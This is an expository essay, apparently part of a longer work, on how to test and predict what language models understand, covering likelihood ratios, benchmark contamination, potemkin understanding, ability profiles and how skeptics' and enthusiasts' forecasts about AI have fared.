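The Brier score grades forecasters, but to compare the two hypotheses we need the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result if the model has the rule, divided by its probability if the model has only memorized pairs. A ratio above 1 favors the rule hypothesis. The result for made-up drugs was six times as probable on that hypothesis, so it is good evidence for it. The brand-name result was equally probable on both hypotheses, so it didn't help decide between them, even though both forecasters earned an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Medical texts use both the brand and generic names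 for most common drugs, so a model that had memorized the pairs would probably have memorized them under both names.

The color code is weak evidence for a similar reason. All its pairs are well known, so a model could have memorized whether each drug makes the other build up or disappear. Transfer to a new task separates the hypotheses only if the task requires something that memorized pairs would not supply.

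If the four results are independent given each hypothesis, their ratios multiply to 6 × 1 × 0.5 × 2.67 = 8. Tom began with odds of 1 to 4 on the rule hypothesis and should now have odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. Ines began with odds of 4 to 1 and should now have odds of 32 to 1, or about 97%. But the results probably aren't independent, because a model that handles made-up drugs is likely to handle rare pairs too. If those two results always went together, the rare pairs would add no evidence and the combined ratio would be 3, which would put Tom at 43%.

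Both forecasters may also be wrong. Many cholesterol drugs have names ending in "-statin", and the model could be relying on that ending. It might then warn that clarithromycin will make nystatin build up and damage a patient's muscles, although nystatin is an antifungal drug that the body barely absorbs when swallowed. If the testers gave their made-up cholesterol drugs names ending in "-statin", this model could do well on them without having the rule. A few questions about drugs with misleading names would reveal that it was relying on the ending.

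### Humanity's First Exam

A real measurement of robustness comes from much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on tasks that most people can do. In one, the model sees a picture and must count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related variants.

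On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. The Google researchers then counted a family as passed only if a model answered all four variants correctly on repeated tries. By this stricter standard, the same five models passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families, with an average of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Another model passed only 18.6% of the families, although it did almost perfectly when one success in several tries was enough.

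The drop from about 97% to 85.8% is too small to be the effect of independent random errors. Passing a family takes at least eight correct answers, because the model answers each of the four variants more than once. A model that got each answer right with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, would pass at most 0.97⁸, or 78%, of the families. The leading models passed more than that, so their wrong answers must cluster on certain questions. This could help anyone who wants to predict failures, since a cluster may have conditions that someone can identify.

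Visual input is one such condition. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with errors on text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. The 73% partly reflects how many questions include an image (316 of 544, or 58%). Together, these figures suggest that questions with images went wrong about twice as often as questions without them. A hospital that plans to send its model photographs of pill bottles should therefore expect more errors than one that types in the names.

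The exam does not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a seed question, which they kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions that would seem absurd to get wrong. These are sensible ways to find weaknesses, but they make the reference cases harder for models than a random sample of everyday questions.

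### Whether the test cases are new

Kelly and colleagues wrote new seed questions and have kept 432 of the 544 questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. Ines and Tom used made-up drugs for a similar reason. Few people outside a company know what text it used to train its models, so a tester who picks a rare pair of real drugs can't be sure that the training text didn't cover that pair.

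Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could check because they studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They looked for training items that restate a test question in different words or give the method for solving it. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. These are minimum figures because the team searched all the data from later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data.

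Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, mostly by searching for matching strings of text, but no method the team tried caught more than 6.5% of the reworded matches. Nearly half of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, also appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets, an oversight that its developers have since fixed.

The team then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen, but it did not improve on a related test made of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that a gain extends to new questions from the same test but not to similar tests. The detective puzzles are a poor comparison, though, because Olmo 3 got only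 28% of them right, when guessing would get about 24%. They may have been too hard for it to show any improvement.

Shallow generalization is a problem for Ines and Tom because it fits neither of their hypotheses. A model might answer 500 new questions about made-up drugs correctly because it has seen thousands of pharmacy exam questions with the same layout, then fail when a nurse describes the same situation in a hurried note. Making up the drugs means the model can't have memorized the answers, but it doesn't make the form of the question new. The forecasters would do better to write some questions as notes and reverse others, giving the level of a drug in a patient's blood and asking which medicine someone might have added.

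### Competence and performance

A model can also fail because of the test itself. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. If a native English speaker says "I swimmed yesterday", we assume they made a slip, not that they don't know the past tense of "swim".

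Psychologists have learned that when an infant fails at a task, the cause may not be a lack of knowledge. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. That test doesn't require skillful hands, and it suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

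A language model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a system can work out what someone mistakenly believes. A model without fine-tuning may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call it "auxiliary oversight" when evaluators ignore such obstacles and conclude that the model lacks the ability. They also warn against dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently.

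Ines could use this to defend the rule hypothesis after the disappointing result with the color code. Red usually signals danger, and a drug that leaves the body too fast can be as dangerous as one that builds up. Perhaps the model correctly identified whether each interaction raised or lowered the drug's level, but answered "red" in both cases.

If the colors caused the trouble, we should also expect the model to learn much faster when the testers replace them with the letters J, K and L. If it doesn't, Ines has to give up this explanation or find another testable one. Firestone describes a case in which an excuse of this kind failed. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract for speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him sign language instead. He learned some words and short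 phrases but never its grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

Whether competence matters depends on the decision. The hospital will use the model with one set of instructions and one way of entering prescriptions, and knowledge the model fails to use in that setup won't help patients. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help make a poison needs to consider competence, because a model that fails the test might still help a criminal who asks in a better way than the tester did.

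In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues also ask whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. The five best models solved every family of questions when one success in several tries was enough, which points to inconsistency. But one success is weak evidence of ability when the answer is easy to guess. If the correct number of mugs is between three and five, a model that can't count them but guesses randomly in that range has about an 80% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

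### Predictions that are too safe

Suppose Tom predicts, with 99% confidence, that the model will say simvastatin and clarithromycin interact. It does, and the prediction gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. If Tom adds 96 predictions like this one to his original four, and all of them come true, his average score improves from 0.291 to 0.012. His record now looks very good, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

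A forecaster can also protect a prediction from failing by choosing an easy threshold or by restricting it to cases the model has already handled. Claims of understanding can be protected in the same way. *Understanding Understanding* reported in 2024 that most models met its standard on the capital cities of countries but failed on larger or more demanding subjects.

The simplest precaution is to compare forecasters only on predictions that both have made, so that easy predictions help them equally. Letting each forecaster choose some of the cases also helps, because Tom has a reason to look for drugs on which Ines's rule would fail. They can discard any prediction whose likelihood ratio would be close to 1 whatever the result, as with the brand names, unless the hospital needs the answer for another reason. It might need the brand-name results, because doctors who write "Zocor" need correct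 warnings.

Predictions can be too broad as well. "The model will do well in pharmacology" covers so much that the hospital wouldn't know from a poor result what to avoid. Even the 500 questions about made-up drugs leave out children, patients with failing kidneys and people who take nine medicines at once. The hospital should choose the range of cases itself, since it knows who its patients are and will have to deal with the errors.

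## How well test results predict performance on new tasks

A good exam score, such as GPT-4's on the bar exam, is as informative about a model as about a person only if the same abilities tend to occur together in both. If they don't, people who hold the prediction-only view need another way to predict performance on new tasks from test results.

### Why a short exam works for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) explains why a few questions are enough to test a person. The paper treats a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. People get such a rule wrong in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make that mistake when defining a haiku and in every haiku they write. An examiner therefore needs only enough questions to rule out the mistakes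 people actually make.

To put this formally, let f be a test-taker's interpretation of a concept, which labels each example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept, but a model may not, because its interpretation may lie outside F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding" when a model answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong. The term refers to Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

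"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested how often models define a concept correctly but fail to use it. It covered 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had to define each concept, then judge whether something was an example of it, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

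The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at production, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%. When judging examples, the models got about 27% of the yes-or-no questions wrong. The published rate is 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means guessing. Models that passed a simulated longer test, which also required several correct judgments, did only modestly better on further questions.

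A model might fail these tasks because it consistently applies a wrong rule, or because it doesn't apply any one rule consistently. To test for inconsistency separately, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then had the same model classify the text in a new conversation. On a scale from 0 (no contradictions) to 1 (no better than guessing), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. The average over nine models was 0.22.

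The paper concludes that the failures reflect incoherence as well as wrong ideas. This conclusion fits GPT-4o, whose contradictions might come from competing mechanisms inside the model. It fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, because that model failed 52% of the editing tasks but hardly ever contradicted itself.

Another test had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades conflicted with the models' own answers about 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This measure doesn't show whether the answer or the grade was wrong. In one case, a model wrote a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but then marked the answer wrong.

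We can't tell from these rates how much worse the models did than people, because Mancoridis and colleagues give no scores from people who took the same tests. To support the claim that people would do better, they give examples of failures. Some of the tasks also seem hard. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 Reddit posts by people wondering whether they were overreacting, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with an expert about whether a post shows it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. But even if the rates fell to zero for these 32 concepts, the logical point would hold, because nobody has a list of the ways a model can misunderstand other concepts.

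These findings are compatible with the prediction-only view, because "models that define a concept correctly often fail to use it" is itself a useful prediction. But it rules out the easiest way to make predictions, which is to assume that a model with one ability also has the abilities that usually accompany it in people.

### Rating what each question demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on this assumption. It aims to predict whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly, including questions from tests the model has never taken. People are poor at this. The paper cites an experiment by Carlini in which human forecasters did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance.

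The method starts with 18 rubrics written by Zhou and colleagues, each of which rates a question on one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and keeping track of what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need. A nineteenth measure is how hard the answer is to guess. On the rubrics, a school problem about enlarging a picture from 4 by 6 centimeters to a width of 10 rates 2 for knowledge of the formal sciences, and an olympiad-style problem about whether a certain kind of polynomial exists rates 5 for quantitative reasoning.

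GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

Next, a model answers all the questions, and the researchers work out its ability on each scale. For natural science, say, they take the questions that demand nothing else at a higher level, and plot the model's success rate at each level of natural science demand. The model's ability is roughly the level where a smooth curve through these points falls to 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. The 18 abilities together make up the model's ability profile.

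Unlike an ability, which is supposed to stay the same, an average score depends on the mix of questions. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Zhou and colleagues point out that Llama averaged 62% on these science questions, and that repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower its average to below 40%. Its success rate at each difficulty level would not change, and neither would its ability.

In the last step, the researchers trained a predictor for each model. The predictor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It takes the 19 ratings of a question and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They trained it directly on which questions the model got right and wrong, without using the ability profile.

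### Can language models reason?

The ratings help explain a long-running disagreement in which both sides could cite test scores. In 2022, some researchers credited language models with complex reasoning. Three years later, others denied that the models could do any nontrivial reasoning, even though they had improved a great deal.

Zhou and colleagues show how one model can supply evidence for both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, got the following scores on four tests that supposedly measure reasoning:

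| Test | Score | What the questions demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning (typically levels 2, 1 and 0 on the three reasoning scales) |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | A lot of reasoning (around level 4, sometimes 5) |

The model's abilities on the three reasoning scales are between 4.2 and 4.5, which is compatible with both the GSM8K score and the last score. Someone who had seen only one of these scores might say that the model can reason, based on GSM8K, or that it can't, based on the last score. A low score on a "reasoning" test doesn't necessarily indicate weak reasoning. On GPQA, for example, a model can fail because it doesn't know enough chemistry.

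This is the best example so far of turning a dispute about a verdict into a question that can be answered, at least approximately: how much reasoning can the AI do before it fails half the time? But the profile explains the order of the scores better than their size. An ability of about 4.3 means success on roughly half of the questions at that level, so a reader of the profile would have expected a score well above 13% on OlymMATH Hard.

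Many benchmarks have names that mislead readers about what they measure. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 20 benchmarks they checked covered a wide range of levels for the abilities it was meant to measure while keeping other demands low. The questions in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied mainly in how much attention a model needed to find the relevant details in a patient's record. A hospital that saw a poor score on it might give the model a calculator when the problem was that the model had overlooked details such as the patient's weight.

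### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues tested their predictors on 15 models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. They measured discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate, so 0 is best.

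A predictor needs to be well calibrated and to distinguish the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. The o1 model got 84.3% of the questions in this battery right. Someone who predicted an 84.3% chance of success for every question would have almost no calibration error, but couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

The researchers compared their method with two others that learn from the text of the questions. One represents each question by the average of its word embeddings (vectors that stand for whole words). The other is a Llama model they fine-tuned to predict success. They tested each predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks, and finally on whole benchmarks, that were missing from its training data. The table gives discrimination, with calibration error in parentheses, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

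| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model at distinguishing questions an AI will answer correctly from those it won't. They do need much less computation once someone has rated the questions: training took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the fine-tuned model. The ratings' advantage appears on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings became useless, presumably because they had picked up which topics a model was good at in the old benchmarks. The demand ratings got worse too, but they kept about 70% of their lead over guessing.

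A score of 0.75 means that, given one answer that will be right and one that will be wrong, the predictor ranks the right one higher three times out of four. That would help a company decide which of two models to send a question to, but it isn't accurate enough for a hospital to pick out the dangerous answers and trust the rest. The calibration error of 0.04 is more impressive, because it means that the predicted success rate on an unfamiliar kind of task is usually close to the real one. The method therefore predicts how often a model will fail on a new task better than it predicts which answers will be wrong.

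The evidence that the predictions depend on the 18 scales is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, that single rating reached a discrimination of about 0.70 on new benchmarks, slightly better than the fine-tuned model and not far behind the full set of ratings. A predictor that used only a question's atypicality, its volume and how hard it was to guess reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks, without any information about reasoning or knowledge. The full set still does best, and leaving out those three ratings lowers its discrimination by only about 0.01 or 0.02, because the ratings overlap. But overall question difficulty explains a good part of what it predicts.

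### Where the predictions break down

The demand ratings lost more discrimination on new benchmarks for o1, which reasons at length before answering, than for GPT-4o, which does not. Discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 for o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The fine-tuned Llama got 0.70 for o1 on the new benchmarks, so the demand ratings were barely better at discrimination, although their calibration was still much better (an error of 0.015 against 0.095).

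In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, so a new benchmark may require a combination that was absent from the predictor's training data. Second, the benchmarks had too few very difficult questions. The best models still answered many of the level 5 questions correctly, and a predictor can't learn where a model starts to fail if its training data contains very few failures.

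That problem has grown, because the leading models of 2026 are far stronger than o1. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar method to jobs, with a battery of 19,535 questions. None reaches level 5 on any scale, and only a small proportion reach level 4. All the questions require language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. A strong model could answer nearly all the questions correctly, and its profile would then show only that its limits lie above the levels tested. Zhou and colleagues extend their curves past level 5, which gives some models abilities of 6 or 7. These figures partly reflect their assumption that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20.

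Harder questions would fix this, at least until the next generation of models, but they would not help with failures that have little to do with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues note that two phrasings of the same question would normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. The predictor then has to give both the same chance of success, so it can account for this sensitivity to phrasing only by making all its predictions less confident.

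The predictor would probably also miss many of the failures in Humanity's First Exam, because a rubric that people find sensible might well give such easy questions low ratings and lead the predictor to forecast success. (The current rubrics cover only text, so they couldn't rate the questions with images.) The predictor may miss potemkins too. Defining a rhyme scheme and writing a poem in it make different demands on verbal expression, so in principle the ratings could distinguish the two tasks. But few questions in the battery demand much verbal expression, and it would take an experiment to find out whether the predictor can forecast these failures.

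All the new benchmarks also consisted of questions written for grading. A nurse's hurried note differs from an exam question more than one exam differs from another, and a model may behave differently in use than in a test. The figure of 0.75 is therefore better evidence about how models will perform on new exams than on new jobs.

### What an ability profile says about a model

An ability profile comes entirely from a model's answers, and some profiles only summarize those answers. *RouteAlign* (2026) describes a system that decides which of several models should handle a request. The system stores each model's average score on past tasks for each capability and level of difficulty, giving more weight to tasks that relied heavily on that capability. If a model has no record at some level, the system uses the nearest level that has one. People can use these averages without believing that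 a model really has a capability, as long as they expect future results to resemble past ones.

Zhou and colleagues use "capabilities" to mean something stronger than average scores, and describe capabilities as "invariable properties of the system". Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the same work, refers to "underlying capabilities that drive their performance". Zhou and colleagues also use the profile to predict how a change in a model's abilities would affect its scores. They argue that if the small DeepSeek model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but a fall to 1 would lower the score sharply. This is a claim about what causes the model's successes, which a table of past averages doesn't support. They offer it as an argument, not as the result of an experiment on the model.

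There is some evidence, though limited, that the profile describes something lasting. Knowing a question's demands helps predict performance on benchmarks that played no part in training the predictor, which should not happen if the profile described nothing beyond the battery. But "invariable" is too strong because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, their way of isolating each scale makes the abilities depend on which demands occur together in the battery.

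The profile is also a weaker predictor than the random forest, which ignores it. To predict from the profile alone, they take the model's ability a and the question's demand d on each scale and compute

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

On a single scale, an ability of 4.5 gives a 92% chance of success on a task with a demand of 2, and a 38% chance on a task with a demand of 5. A formula then averages the results for all 18 scales, together with the chance of guessing the answer. Across the battery, the best version of this method had a discrimination of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.84 and 0.01 for the random forest on familiar tasks.

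The predictions are poorly calibrated partly because the formula can give a model a high chance of success when it lacks a necessary ability. Suppose a question has four options, and a model has a 5% chance on one scale and a 90% chance on each of the other 17. The formula gives it a 76% chance of answering correctly, even if the question can't be answered without the ability measured by the first scale. A profile of separate abilities doesn't show how they combine. To find that out, Zhou and colleagues need either a better theory of the model or many more of its answers.

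An ability profile is more than a bare prediction because it attributes a lasting disposition to a model, much as "brittle" does to a glass. But it doesn't explain what inside the model produces that disposition, which the structural view requires. In Chen and colleagues' terms, it belongs with ability-based accounts of understanding. People who hold the prediction-only view can still use the profile, as long as they treat the disposition as a hypothesis that the next benchmark could refute.

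## How forecasts based on verdicts about understanding have fared

If verdicts about understanding help people predict what models will do, forecasts based on those verdicts should often have come true. Skeptics and enthusiasts have each made a few forecasts specific enough to check.

### An octopus, a bear and a table

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They illustrated this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts replying in place of one of them. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk but to fail when a question concerned objects it had never perceived. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) mentions one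 such question, which was how to build a coconut catapult. In another, an islander facing a bear asks how to use some sticks for defense.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, how to fend off a bear with sticks, and got no useful advice. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no model trained purely on text would manage arithmetic. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) suggested that a reasonably creative answer to the bear question was not so unrealistic. Today any leading chatbot gives sensible advice about the bear and can add three and five.

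In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) thinks the forecast about arithmetic failed because it made too little allowance for inductive bias. Many rules fit any finite list of sums, but a learner that prefers simple rules can arrive at addition. Astronomers worked out how the planets move in a similar way. Kepler relied largely on observations that Tycho Brahe had already made and, like the octopus, could not experiment on his subject.

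The verdict that these systems lack meaning may still be right. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds Bender and Koller's argument convincing if "meaning" refers to a relation between language and something outside language. On that definition, a system that deals only in text lacks meaning however well it answers, and the paper warns against citing the argument as evidence of a particular weakness in current models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* retells Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment so that the islanders never notice the octopus. A reader of this version can still conclude that the messages mean nothing to the octopus, but can't predict from this that it will fail.

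In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. His reason was that no text explains this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered such questions easily.

Either some text does contain the information, or a model can work it out from text about related things, such as trays and carts. Defenders of LeCun, or of Bender and Koller, can object that developers now train models on images and people's ratings of answers as well as text. That is a fair reason to doubt that anyone has run exactly the test these skeptics had in mind, but it also means their forecasts applied to fewer real systems than readers probably assumed.

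Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun now believes in language models for coding and mathematics but considers them "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. This view, unlike the earlier "never," gives users some idea of where to expect trouble.

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3's mistakes. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person was dead. Later models correctly describe the mixture as harmless, but this doesn't make Marcus and Davis wrong, because their examples described GPT-3 and didn't predict what later models would do. Marcus had come closer to a forecast earlier that year, after GPT-2 failed to add 2 and 1. As the blogger Scott Alexander recounts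 in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Marcus suggested it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". This was poor advice for building a program that could add, since later models built with the same approach could do so.

### A bet about pictures

Alexander's bet is the best-specified forecast on either side. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but if a prompt asked for the fox to wear the lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Combining parts as a description requires is called compositionality. Alexander expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter named Vitor replied that the main problem was a missing "internal world model", and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a human-level AI.

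They bet $100 on five prompts. One called for a stained glass image of a woman in a library, with a raven perched on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced a picture that was correct in every detail. The scores rose slowly:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who scored it |
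|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge, a data-labeling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the agreed judge |

Vitor lost, but Alexander had also been far too optimistic. The "few months" turned into more than two years. In September 2022 he announced that Imagen had passed three prompts, but Surge's labelers allowed only one, pointing out, among other things, that the llama did not really have a bell on its tail. Traders on prediction markets were also too optimistic, giving a 62% chance that Surge would declare him the winner on the models available at the end of 2023. Scoring involved judgment even with fixed prompts. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Imagen 3 with four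 prompts, one more than Alexander did.

The terms also made it possible to win with an unreliable model. Suppose a model gets each picture right only 10% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With ten tries at each prompt, a model that failed nine times out of ten would have a 65% chance of passing any one of the five. It would pass three or more about 77% of the time, so it would probably have won the bet for Alexander. GPT-4o did much better than the bet required, getting all five right on the first try.

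Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won but denies that AI has mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they or pictures like them could have entered the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel.

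Leaked prompts can't explain everything, because Marcus also found that GPT-4o could draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. The simplest explanation is that the model had a real but limited ability to combine parts. Alexander also found a limit when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compares the model to a person trying to remember a long list of instructions after hearing it once, but admits he can't prove it.

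A model can perform well enough to refute Vitor's forecast and still lack the general competence that Marcus cares about. Nobody had to examine GPT-4o's internals to settle the bet, and the result does not show whether GPT-4o has a world model, because the five prompts might not require one.

### Where the skeptics were right

Skeptics have done better when they predicted that models would remain unreliable. At a scientific meeting in Denver in 2024, Melanie Mitchell said the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation", according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*. By this definition, anyone who says models lack understanding is also predicting that they will fail in unfamiliar conditions.

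Mitchell and Martha Lewis had tested this with letter puzzles. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm. They then changed the order of the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u. With that swap, v comes after b, so rstb should become rstv. People still did well, but every GPT model in the study got worse.

The models they tested are old now, but the general prediction still holds. In Humanity's First Exam, even the leading models of late 2026 answer some very easy questions inconsistently. In 2025 Marcus found half a dozen clear failures of compositionality in GPT-4o in under an hour, and his version of the prediction is that such examples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. "Easy to find" is vague, but people could score the forecast fairly by giving a tester an hour and counting the failures.

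Confident errors have also persisted. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes someone asking Claude how likely an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis was to succeed within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The proof appeared, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.999, almost the worst possible. One bad forecast doesn't establish a rate of error, but Claude's certainty is striking because Claude itself had helped produce the proof.

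These successes deserve less credit than they might seem to, because "models will still make foolish mistakes" is a safe prediction about nearly any system.

### Two results in mathematics

In *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?*, a column from about 2024, the mathematician Keith Devlin based forecasts on the verdict that language models process "Not meanings, text". He argued that people can therefore solve some problems that AI can't, and suggested that one of them might be the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought a model could conceivably produce an original theorem by noticing a pattern in existing mathematics, but called this "perhaps highly unlikely". However, he also guessed that models would soon give people valuable help with problems like the Riemann hypothesis.

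The unlikely event happened in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. According to the announcement, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^1.014 is only about 21% larger than n, but the gap grows with n faster than the conjecture allows.

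The general-purpose model found the proof without human guidance, using ideas from algebraic number theory, which few people expected to be relevant. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were already known, though applying them to this problem seems to have been new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Someone can still hold that models only recombine what they have read, but must then accept that recombination can settle a question that experts had failed to answer for 80 years.

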